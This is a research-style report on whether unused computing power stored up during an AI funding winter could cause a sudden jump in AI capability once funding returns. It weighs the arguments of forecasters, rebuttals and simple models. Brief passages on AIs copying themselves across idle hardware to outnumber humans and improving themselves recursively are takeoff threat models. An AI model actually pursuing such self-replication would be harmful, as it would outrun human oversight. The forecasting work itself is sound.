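# Hardware overhang after an AI winter: whether unused computing power could cause a sudden jump in AI

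## What a hardware overhang is, and what counts as an AI winter

A hardware overhang is a gap between the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) developers could quickly obtain and what they are using. When the gap is wide, a developer that starts using the extra computing power may be able to build much more capable systems quickly, without waiting for new inventions. People who study the future of AI worry about overhangs mainly because a sudden jump in capability would leave governments, companies and safety researchers little time to adjust.

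One forecast connects the idea to an AI winter, a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. In this forecast, chips keep getting cheaper during the winter while AI developers buy few of them. When funding returns, it buys far more computation than before, and AI leaps ahead. The forecast is harder to test than it looks, partly because "overhang" has more than one meaning and partly because most of the published argument is about legal limits on AI rather than winters.

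### Compute and what it buys

People who work on AI call computing power "compute". LessWrong's glossary entry *Compute* defines the term to include memory, storage and networking, but estimates usually count either arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or chips.

A company that wants an AI model for translating contracts might own 1,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Training is the computation that produces the model. The chips process a large body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. If training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it uses about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference is running the finished model, in this case to translate contracts for customers. If each copy of the model needs eight chips, the 1,000 chips used for training can then run 125 copies at once.

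In real models, the difference between the computing power needed for training and for running is wider. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, estimated that OpenAI trained its model GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and could run it on about eight. The reader added that the difference grows with model size. A model three times as large needs about nine times as much computing power to train, because developers also train it on more data, but only about three times as much to run.

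If the company's chips cost $30,000 each, all 1,000 cost $30 million. Some years later, a new chip at the same price does twice as many operations per second. Price-performance, the amount of computation that one dollar of hardware buys, has doubled. The company can now repeat its training run on 500 chips for $15 million, or spend $30 million again and do twice the computation. If researchers have also found a training method that reaches the same quality with half the operations, the cost of repeating the run falls further, to $7.5 million. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields.

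The two kinds of gain multiply, and the second can be the larger. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on LessWrong, cites a 2010 report by a council of scientific advisers to the US president on a standard problem in production planning. Computers solved it about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. (This is a single problem, and not one about training AI, so the split need not carry over.)

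Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) going to training. The projection accounts for the chips that rival laboratories will hold and those that will be used for inference. The largest training runs matter most here because they produce the most capable AI systems.

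### Two meanings of overhang

The older meaning is about running AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short definition by a group that researches AI forecasting, describes a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time somebody writes the software. Owners could then switch that hardware to AI and run many copies of the first powerful system almost at once. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is instead very expensive and stays rare for a while.

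In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) estimated that millions of copies of a human-level AI could run at once if it were built like today's language models. Devrandom's example was Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 GPU running this model produces about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second. If a useful copy needs 40 tokens per second, each GPU can run 50 copies and the cluster can run about 1.2 million.

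A commenter objected that memory would run out long before arithmetic capacity did. Each copy needs its own working memory for the text it is processing, and if that took up half of all the memory in use, a million copies would need almost a million GPUs. Meta's cluster would then hold about 24,000 copies, a fiftieth of the original figure. That many copies of a powerful AI would still comfortably meet the AI Impacts definition.

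OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relied on this older meaning in a well-known argument for building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) sooner. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that AGI seemed safer if it arrived early rather than late, in part because there would be "less of a compute overhang". If the first such systems needed most of the world's hardware, nobody could suddenly run thousands of them. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues in reply that if training uses up the hardware, the end of training frees that hardware to run a great many copies.

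The newer meaning is about building AI. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts says that an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable, especially with larger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to. An overhang can therefore be measured in factors of ten of training compute. A laboratory that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP but could quickly train with 10²⁷ has an overhang of two factors of ten.

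Hardware overhang has no settled definition. When Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, asked friends what the term meant, their answers varied. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thinks this concept is useless because a tiny amount of hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods. Stein-Perlman recommends avoiding the term or defining it at every use, and suggests that the best candidate for a standard definition is how easily the largest training runs could be enlarged. According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, the sense in which running a trained model takes little computing power has become less common. *Computing Overhang* uses the term in a third way, where the surprise comes from a new algorithm that makes far better use of existing computers.

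The contract-translating company shows that either of the two main kinds of overhang can exist without the other. Suppose that its 1,000 chips are the only ones in the world and that it uses all of them for training. No one can train a larger model, so there is no overhang in the newer sense. But the day after training ends, the chips are free to run 125 copies of the model, so there is an overhang in the older sense. Suppose instead that a law lets the company use only 100 of its 1,000 chips for training. Repealing the law would allow a training run ten times as large, so there is an overhang in the newer sense. But if the larger model needed all 1,000 chips to answer questions, only one copy could run, and there would be no overhang in the older sense.

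The forecast about winters depends on the newer meaning of "hardware overhang", because in that forecast returning money would quickly pay for much larger training runs. The opening definition uses this meaning, and so does the rest of the report wherever the term stands alone. Cheap chips could also run many copies of whatever those training runs produced, but this further consequence needs its own argument.

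### What counts as an AI winter

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984. At that year's annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Roger Schank and other researchers who remembered the funding cuts of the 1970s warned that enthusiasm for AI had become excessive. They described a chain reaction, like that of a nuclear winter, in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then to funders, and serious research would end.

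An AI winter can be defined as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI. This is a stricter test than loss of enthusiasm, which is a poor test on its own because moods change from month to month and are hard to measure. A year of bad headlines would not count as a winter, nor would a plateau in which spending stops growing but stays high.

Historians usually count two AI winters, both of which came after researchers had promised much more than they delivered. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts in AI research. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had funded AI generously until then, began to demand results with military uses. The second winter lasted from about 1987 to 1993, though some accounts extend it to 2000. It began when the market for Lisp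 machines, computers built specially for AI programs, collapsed within a year. Companies later abandoned many of the "expert systems" they had spent heavily on.

These dates are based on cancelled programmes and failed companies rather than measured total investment, so the 50% test fits them only loosely. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that the 1970s saw a general winter. Membership of the main professional group for AI in the United States rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, during the supposed winter, so a field can evidently keep gaining people while funding for its big laboratories shrinks.

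A fall in share prices alone is not a winter either. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, wrote at the end of November 2026 that AI shares were falling sharply although AI was making incredible progress. Cahn, a startup investor, blamed the fall on a recognition that spending on data centres and equipment had become unsustainable. Lower share prices do not directly reduce companies' annual spending, but they make it harder to raise money, which could start a winter. If investment then fell by half, that would count as a winter, however good the models were. It would differ from the earlier two winters, in which the technology had disappointed its backers.

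### How a winter differs from a policy pause

A policy pause is a legal or agreed limit on AI development. It may stop large training runs entirely or only slow their growth. In the same 2023 statement that warned of overhang, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed principles for legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

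Investors were still interested when Amodei made the first of these appeals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, was speaking of a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A limit imposed in such conditions would hold back companies that still had money and customers and wanted to continue, and they could start spending on the day it ended. In an AI winter, by contrast, developers may train models as large as they like, but few people will pay for them, and there is no fixed date on which that changes.

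Most writing on overhang is about pauses. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute would lead to rapid progress later only if the limit ended suddenly (or developers found a way round it) and progress could return largely to where it would otherwise have been. The post mentions that a rapid increase in funding or a drop in the cost of compute could also let laboratories enlarge their training runs quickly, but it expressly leaves aside that possibility, which is the subject of the forecast about winters.

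Both conditions can be applied to an AI winter, but each changes. The first becomes whether investors' money returns in a rush or over many years as confidence recovers. The second becomes whether there is catch-up growth, meaning faster progress after an interruption, which brings a technology back to its earlier trend. Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In one, a laboratory that stops for three years soon reaches the point it would have reached without stopping. In the other, it resumes at its old speed and remains three years behind permanently. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between them and does not claim to know where. A winter could shift the outcome toward either model, since it changes what happens to chips, people and companies in the meantime.

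A reader's example in the discussion of RobertM (2024), *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, shows how an argument about pauses can fail to apply to winters. The reader imagines a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three new generations of chips, each about four times as good as the last. Afterwards, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much compute (4 × 4 × 4). This pace is very optimistic. The example also assumes that Nvidia keeps designing and selling better chips throughout, which a winter puts in doubt. During a pause on large training runs, AI companies would still need chips to serve their existing customers, whereas during a winter many of those orders might disappear.

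*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) distinguishes between improvements to a technology's own design and improvements to one of its inputs. For AI, these are better algorithms and better hardware. If an interruption stops work on the technology while the input keeps improving, an overhang of the newer kind builds up. A winter would certainly reduce work on AI, but it is much less clear that hardware would keep improving as before.

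### What a winter could store and what it could lose

The stored compute left by an AI winter could take two forms. Chips already in data centres could survive, idle or doing other work, until AI developers wanted them again. New chips could also become cheaper per unit of computation, so the same budget would buy more when funding returned. Separately from compute, researchers could keep raising algorithmic efficiency with small experiments, so that every stored chip would yield more capability later.

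But other things that AI progress depends on decay without money. Engineers who know how to run very large training runs may leave for other industries, and AI Impacts lists access to talent among the benefits that a laboratory gains from AI progress. Chipmakers may cancel factories that they would have built for AI customers. Experience also goes out of date or never accumulates. In Stein-Perlman's example, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a laboratory that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, but nobody completes the intermediate run during a winter long enough for much unused compute to build up. Revenue from AI, which pays for larger models when sales are good, would be lowest when the stored chips were cheapest.

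## The case that a winter would store up a sudden jump

Most of the case for a sudden jump after an AI winter comes from arguments about other delays: slow scientific progress, legal pauses and market crashes. The strongest version has four premises.

1. Chips keep getting better and cheaper during the winter, even though AI developers buy few of them.
2. AI developers can use the improved chips. Better phone processors would not count unless they also made it cheaper to train AI.
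3. Funding returns quickly, within a year or two rather than over a decade.
4. More compute yields more capable AI at once, without years of further research.

If all four hold, developers can soon train much larger models after a winter than anyone trained before it. Gains in capability that would otherwise have been spread over the winter then arrive close together.

The argument depends most on the premise that chips keep improving. Without cheaper chips, a restored budget buys only the training run it bought before the winter, so the returning money mostly restores what was lost. The speed at which funding returns affects how abruptly developers close the gap between the computing power they could use and what they do use, but it does not create that gap. A winter also makes the premise less likely to hold, because it removes many of the customers who pay for new chips. The people who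 first argued that a delay could lead to a sudden jump did not have to worry about this, because the computer industry hardly depended on AI in 2010.

### Why late AI might be sudden AI

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a philosophy of computing conference in Munich in October 2010. They started from an argument that several well-known forecasters had made. It holds that processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap within several decades, and that somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

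*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to working software, since people could have a very fast computer and still not know how to program it to think. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each side of this dispute should expect once human-level AI exists. They assumed that such an AI is more effective the more hardware it has, because it can run faster, think more powerfully or work as many copies at once.

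If hardware is the bottleneck, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as a large enough computer becomes affordable. That computer will be one of the largest in the world, so little computing power will be left to run more copies. Any "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, can at first go only about as fast as new hardware arrives.

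Now suppose that software is the bottleneck. Hardware becomes powerful enough for human-level AI and keeps improving while researchers still lack some essential idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a few very fast ones. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the idea comes 20 years after the hardware was ready, the money that would have run one copy at the start of that period will run about 1,000.

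AI should therefore arrive gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late. Sandberg thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". Altman's case for building AGI early rests on the same reasoning. *If Anyone Builds It* calls his case a hollow excuse because he then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

Sandberg argued that software was the bottleneck because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally large improvement in machine intelligence. Faster computers had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often produced larger jumps. Sandberg's explanation was that discoveries have to come in sequence. Each experiment takes time, and nobody can design the next one until the results are in, so 10,000 people working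 for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten.

That evidence is dated, because since 2010 developers have made AI much more capable largely by training it with more compute. This puts AI closer to the hardware-limited case, where Shulman and Sandberg would expect gradual change. Whether a winter would move AI back toward the software-limited case depends on what caused it. If investors leave because larger models have stopped improving, researchers are again waiting for an idea while hardware gets cheaper, and the 2010 argument applies almost unchanged. If investors leave because spending has become unsustainable while the models are still getting better, as Cahn described in late 2026, researchers lack money instead. The 2010 argument then gives much less reason to expect a sudden jump, and the forecast of one has to rely on larger training runs.

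Sandberg concluded that if AI seems to make little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, people should prepare institutions for a late and sudden breakthrough. He thought this would be very hard, because few groups would expect the breakthrough and nobody has much incentive to maintain protections against something that looks unlikely. As alternatives, he suggested removing the software obstacles earlier or pursuing brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a scanned human brain), in the hope that hardware would limit its progress. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, the long trend of exponential improvement in chips, but doubted that anyone would want to.

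### What Bostrom added

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes the same case, in which the software arrives late and hardware is already cheap. AIs could then copy themselves across existing computers until they outnumbered humans, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. The article treats overhang as one of two separate reasons to expect a sudden transition. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself and so gets better at making the next improvement. The two would reinforce each other, since plentiful hardware would let many copies of such an AI work on further improvements.

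Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, offers a simple formula for the speed of such a transition. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort triples while recalcitrance halves, intelligence grows six times as fast. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low for hardware, because a project might increase its computing power by several factors of ten by buying more hardware. He also expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because its new abilities will attract interest and investment.

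The point about investment is a reason to think that funding could return quickly after a winter. One striking result might bring investors back, and they would find hardware far cheaper than when they left. But somebody would first have to achieve that result with the limited funding available during the winter, so on this account a breakthrough in method would have to come before the cheap hardware made a difference.

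### Why a longer interruption might mean a larger jump

Nora Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* quantifies how overhang could grow during a policy pause. Belrose observes that most proposals would stop work on AI software but not hardware research, which is politically harder to pause because GPUs also serve consumer electronics, business and science. Belrose assumes that the price-performance of GPUs would continue to double every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of *T* years, each dollar would buy 2^(*T*/2.5) times as much computation, or 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use the whole improvement for training.

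Lifting the pause gradually would only partly help. If governments spread the return to the trend over five years after a ten-year pause, the hardware legally available for a given budget would grow 64-fold in those five years, because the normal fourfold rise in price-performance would multiply the sixteenfold backlog. Belrose worries about this because researchers make AI safe by watching how it behaves and correcting what goes wrong, and a rapid jump leaves little time for either.

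However, Belrose also argues in the essay that progress is gradual by default, because neural networks' capabilities follow a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns. The same power law would make the jump in capability after a pause much smaller than the jump in compute.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, formally models a similar mechanism. In the model, an AI laboratory's compute doubles every six months regardless of how it is used. The laboratory normally spends half of its compute on making AI more capable. If it waits a year before starting, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original schedule, one year late, with an eighth of the total instead of half. Gan proposes using the freed compute for safety research.

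A less cautious laboratory could go back to spending half. In Gan's model, four times the compute doubles the speed of research. Development that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11, and the laboratory finishes roughly five months late instead of twelve. In the model, this catch-up growth comes as faster progress over most of a year rather than an overnight jump.

A winter would weaken this mechanism considerably. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, whereas price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years grows by about a third. Most of the difference comes from companies buying more hardware, which they stop doing in a winter. Only the smaller part of Gan's growth, from better price-performance, could continue, and only if chipmakers keep improving their products for other customers.

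Pauses could also end badly for reasons that have little to do with chip prices. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes an overhang of algorithms, as well as of compute, among the ways a pause could backfire. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, raises the possibility that many developers would gather just below the level a moratorium forbids, ready to race when it lifts. A winter is less likely to bring developers so close together, because no limit would hold back the leaders while others caught up, and some of those others would go bankrupt.

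A pause might even prolong itself, because a government that expects a jump when it lifts the pause may hesitate while the overhang keeps growing. A winter creates the opposite incentive. As computation gets cheaper, an investor has to risk less money to try something ambitious, so somebody is likely to start spending before the overhang gets very large. Cheaper hardware also improves existing models by making it affordable to have them generate many possible answers, compare them and check their own work. Better products could bring customers back early. Both effects make a long winter followed by a single enormous jump less likely than the pause arguments suggest.

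### Cheap chips and freed researchers

Another version of the argument starts from a market crash and does not depend on chips improving. If customers lose interest in AI and companies stop training new models, the data centres built during the boom are underused. The price of renting compute slumps, perhaps to little more than the cost of electricity and maintenance. Researchers who remain in the field can then run large experiments cheaply for as long as the chips last.

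During an AI winter, many researchers may conclude that training ever larger transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on text from the internet is a dead end. Without investors and managers pressing them to release products, they could follow their curiosity and try new designs, some of which might need much less compute and data. When funding returned, developers would have better methods as well as cheap hardware, and the two gains would multiply.

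This version gives a reason why the missing idea might turn up during a winter, whereas the 2010 argument leaves that to chance. Sandberg's view of discovery also gives it some support. If ideas depend more on the passing of time than on how many people look for them, a field that shrinks by half loses much less than half of its chance of a breakthrough.

The argument is weakest in what it assumes about researchers. A crash that ends their product work may also end their salaries, and those who leave for another industry will have little use for cheap compute. It is also unclear whether a small, poorly funded field would find what a large, rich one had missed. It might if commercial pressure had kept nearly everyone on the same approach during the boom, but that explanation of the boom's failure is a guess.

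Low compute prices could also keep some AI companies in business. If compute accounts for more than half of a company's costs, a slump in compute prices makes its existing products much cheaper to run. The company can cut training and research, keep serving its remaining users at lower prices and wait for investors to return. A large funding round just before the crash would help, although investors often pay in instalments and can withhold later payments. A company with long compute contracts signed at boom prices would save little. But any company that survived would still have people who know how to run large training jobs, so it could use new money much faster than a start-up could.

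### Whether a slightly weaker AI would use up the hardware first

The main logical objection to all these versions is that AI does not arrive in a single step. Before one team built an AI that became very powerful by using a large stock of idle hardware, another team would probably have built a slightly weaker one that used the same hardware with somewhat worse algorithms or training data. An even weaker one would have come before that. Each would use more of the available compute than the one before it, so capability would increase gradually rather than jump.

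A participant in the 2014 discussion of *Superintelligence 6* raised a form of this objection. If hardware is cheap and useful, they argued, it would be surprising if a project close to human-level AI were not already using a lot of it. They also doubted that an AI would reach human level before reading the internet, since it would probably have read most of it on the way. That last point was a good prediction, as developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text while the models were still far below human level at most things.

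Defenders of the overhang argument reply that AI can be unable to make good use of the extra hardware, however much there is, until someone has a decisive idea. In that case, no slightly weaker AI would have used up the hardware first. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, calls this a case of "missing gears", because a machine that lacks one gear may do nothing useful until somebody fits it. Its example is brain emulation, where 99% of the work would presumably deliver far less than 99% of the capability.

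The reply works, but it changes what explains the jump. Another participant in the 2014 discussion pointed out that if the jump depends on a sudden breakthrough, the breakthrough itself needs explaining, and the unused hardware cannot explain it.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that if hardware is the last thing needed for human-level AI, a jump requires that an AI with almost enough compute be much less capable than one with enough, which would break the existing trend. If software is the last thing needed, a jump requires either a "missing gear" or so few remaining breakthroughs that each accounts for a large part of the problem. By the project's count, AI has had perhaps three major paradigms so far, the latest being deep learning, and about ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. "Few" remaining would mean at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. If dozens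 remain, the last would probably be a modest improvement on AI that was already nearly as useful.

The project does not treat an overhang as sufficient for a jump, because developers could use it up gradually as they approached human-level AI. In its view, the overhang matters when something else causes a jump. Systems that suddenly become able to use a large stock of hardware will then go much further than they would have without it.

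Thresholds might also lie in what AI can do rather than in how people build it. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%. This continues the trend on a graph, but if the more accurate model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, it may be able to run a company when its predecessor could only write news articles. If Anyone Builds It compares such a change to the step from chimpanzees to humans, which was gradual from generation to generation but too fast for other animals to adapt to. It adds that an AI that at first needs much of the world's computing power might soon design algorithms and chips that make it possible to run a thousand smarter AIs. Thresholds like these could produce a jump with or without a winter, so they are a reason to worry about AI progress in general more than about winters.

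One part of the objection is that someone would already have used the cheap hardware. That doesn't hold in a winter, because nobody would pay for the training runs. Developers couldn't afford to build the slightly weaker AI that would otherwise have come first, so an overhang that competition would use up in ordinary years can grow.

The same difficulty arises when funding returns. If budgets recover over five or six years, developers will build intermediate models, both to earn revenue and to learn how to manage larger training runs, and each model will use some of the accumulated hardware. A sudden jump would require either investors returning almost all at once or a new method that makes the cheap hardware far more useful than it was the year before.

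## The case that progress would resume without catching up

Even if investors returned all at once after a winter, developers might not catch up to where they would have been without it. On this view, the field would start again from roughly where it stopped, at roughly its old speed, so the interruption would mostly delay AI.

### Two models of an interruption

Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts illustrates its two simple models, full catch-up and permanent delay, with a sketch graph that plots either capability or the size of the largest training run against time. A red line shows uninterrupted progress, and three other lines each include a pause. After the pause, the purple line nearly rejoins the red one, the green line rises at the old rate but stays below it, and the blue line closes part of the gap. If the largest training run normally triples every year, a three-year stop opens a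 27-fold gap (3 × 3 × 3). Developers close almost all of that gap in a short burst in the purple case, while in the green case they go back to tripling once a year and never close it.

Stein-Perlman expects something like the blue line, and gives the reasons mostly as open questions. One is how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had done a training run of the same size in 2018. If only slightly weaker, capability comes mainly from compute, and a developer that suddenly gets the compute gets most of the capability too. If far weaker, much of GPT-4's quality came from methods and experience that people built up after 2018. Another question is whether a laboratory could quickly carry out a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, far larger than any tried when the post appeared in 2023, without wasting most of the computation. The possibilities range from money turning efficiently into compute, which alone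 determines capability, to almost no gain from spending much more than anyone has spent on a run before.

Stein-Perlman thinks later AI progress depends on earlier progress, which would also prevent full catch-up. Laboratories learn from each training run, AI tools speed up research, products bring in revenue and usage data, and impressive systems attract investors and researchers. Frightening capabilities may slow progress by putting people off or provoking regulation, but Stein-Perlman thinks the net effect is positive. Developers therefore lose the progress they would have made during an interruption and some of the later progress that would have built on it.

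A winter cuts more of these loops than a pause on training does, because sales, usage data and investment may also shrink. But the tools would survive. Cahn reported at the end of November 2026 that AI had become very good at hardware engineering and could design chips. A small team with such tools might keep more work going through a winter than a team of the same size could have in 2023, when Stein-Perlman was writing.

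### Why every input might slow at once

The forecast of a jump depends on hardware continuing to improve while the other inputs to AI progress stall. RobertM argues in *Against argument from overhang risk* that an interruption would slow all the inputs together, because chip research, chip factory construction, the tools and infrastructure for large training runs, algorithms research and recruitment all depend partly on demand from AI developers. RobertM would find a sharp rebound much less surprising if a pause held back only one input and everything else continued at full speed.

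Several of these inputs also have to come back in order. Engineers cannot test a data centre full of new chips until a manufacturer has made them, and some faults in very large training runs appear only during an attempt. Returning investors can pay for more engineers, but developers still have to wait for a run to finish before they have its results. RobertM therefore expects that working through much of an overhang after a pause might take developers nearly as long as making the same progress without the pause.

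RobertM's main concern is whether a pause would leave safety researchers with less time to work with advanced models. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would normally take a couple of years, a rebound would shorten it substantially only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. RobertM doubts that they could. This is a weaker claim than saying there would be no catching up at all, because it would still hold if progress ran well above its old rate for three or four years after a winter.

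As evidence, RobertM cites the hardware shortage of 2023, when AI developers wanted more chips than they could get. A reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if chips are the bottleneck, several years of better chips should produce a spike. RobertM answered that a manufacturer that expanded cautiously during a boom would be even more cautious after losing its biggest customers. The reader blamed the shortage on physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and on Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist makes more profit by producing less.

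Both explanations of the 2023 chip shortage imply that if funding returned suddenly after a winter, chipmakers could not quickly fill the new orders and prices would rise. But the shortage is evidence only about new chips. After a winter, there might also be a large stock of half-used data centres left over from the earlier boom, which did not exist in 2023.

The same reader estimated the size of the feared rebound. The reader combined the 64-fold gain from three generations of chips with an equal gain from better algorithms, and assumed that companies would double their spending on one run each year, an eightfold rise over three years. Multiplied together, these make a training run effectively about 32,000 times larger. RobertM objected that this assumes laboratories become steadily more willing to spend throughout the pause. That assumption fails in a winter, when by definition spending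 falls by at least half. Without the spending factor, the gain is 4,096-fold, and even that assumes chipmakers and researchers keep working as if there were no winter.

A formal version of the argument comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of software task, timed by how long it takes people, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They model it with two equations:

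Time horizon = F(A × C)

Growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. *F* converts effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ sets the benefit of extra experiments. Algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute, so a slowdown in compute slows capability growth both directly, through training compute, and indirectly, through algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

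Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The model leaves out researchers, but adding them does not change the result if growth in the research workforce slows along with growth in compute. They think such a slowdown is plausible, and a winter would almost certainly cause one. They tested one of the model's predictions on two families of language models and found it roughly right, but they do not consider so small a test decisive. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without more compute.

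These equations describe the slowdown well, but they don't imply a permanent delay. In the simplest case (β = λ = 1), algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the total experimental compute used to date. If experimental compute normally triples each year, most of that total comes from the latest year. After three years without growth in compute, efficiency would be about 16% of its trend. If experimental compute then jumped straight back to its own trend, efficiency would recover to 72% within a year and 91% within two. If compute instead resumed tripling from its winter level, the field would end up about three years behind. So in this model, capability catches up as far as compute does, with algorithms adding only a short delay. The equations leave out skilled people and working infrastructure, which RobertM thinks would also be missing.

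### Why overhangs seem to be rare

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger finds no good example and suggests several explanations, while calling them speculative. One applies only to legal bans. Governments rarely lift a ban completely on the planned date, because the coalition that won it still exists and now has the status quo on its side, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. When a ban does end, stricter rules than before often replace it. An AI winter doesn't face comparable political resistance to ending. It can end without a legislature's vote, and one rich investor who changes their mind can start the recovery. In this respect, a rebound is more plausible after a winter than after a ban.

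The other explanations also apply to an AI winter, some more strongly. New technologies depend on enthusiasm because they often earn little and have to raise money on promises. A ban leads investors to expect that the technology will not be the next big thing, even if they still believe it works. In a winter, lost enthusiasm may be the original cause. If investors left because AI disappointed them, they need a reason to believe in it again, and it isn't obvious that cheaper chips would give them that reason.

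Heninger expects venture capital to leave quickly and perhaps return quickly, and talent to leave and return more slowly. During a ban that people expect to last more than a few years, students choose other fields and some researchers change careers. A reader of RobertM's post doubted that this would happen in a pause shorter than about five years. That may be right about a pause, when companies can keep paying their staff while they wait for it to end. It applies less to a winter, when companies lay people off regardless of how long those people expect the winter to last.

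Some evidence suggests that money and people leave AI less readily than Heninger supposes. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, found that funding fell by 67% for computer vision and by 86% in two years for business automation. But private investment in AI as a whole never stayed at half its former level for long, because the money moved to another kind of AI. Over four decades, other companies absorbed 60% to 80% of failed AI companies. Many founders of the latest Chinese AI companies came from the previous wave of computer vision and self-driving firms.

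This is evidence against the idea that a crash scatters a field, but most of it comes from years when another part of AI was still attracting money. In a winter across the whole field, there would be few buyers for failed companies and no boom elsewhere in AI for engineers to join. Figures on private investment also leave out the 1970s cuts in government research funding. Huxiu also found that the current boom relies increasingly on the largest technology companies' own money and on debt, including an estimated $680 billion or more in AI-related bonds. After losses, lenders may return more slowly than venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail.

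Heninger's last explanation is weaker demand for the key input. Jet engines kept improving while nobody was using them to set land speed records, because record-breaking cars were a tiny share of the engine market. But AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. This explanation applies to a winter at least as much as to a ban, because orders for chips to run existing models may fall too.

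Heninger concludes that after a ban, progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to leap ahead. A slower rate would put AI below even Stein-Perlman's green line. The record of other technologies adds little support for this conclusion. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in any technology, with around five verified cases, but a field that fully caught up after a three-year winter would jump by only about three years of progress on that measure.

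### Whether customers would keep the industry going

Critics of RobertM's argument reply that demand for chips also comes from outside AI laboratories. Gamers bought GPUs long before language models existed, and businesses would keep running existing models while large training runs were on hold. They would also put those models to new uses, such as robotics. One reader added that chipmakers have multi-year commitments, so they would cut research late, if at all. Students would also have little reason to avoid the field if existing AI is already useful.

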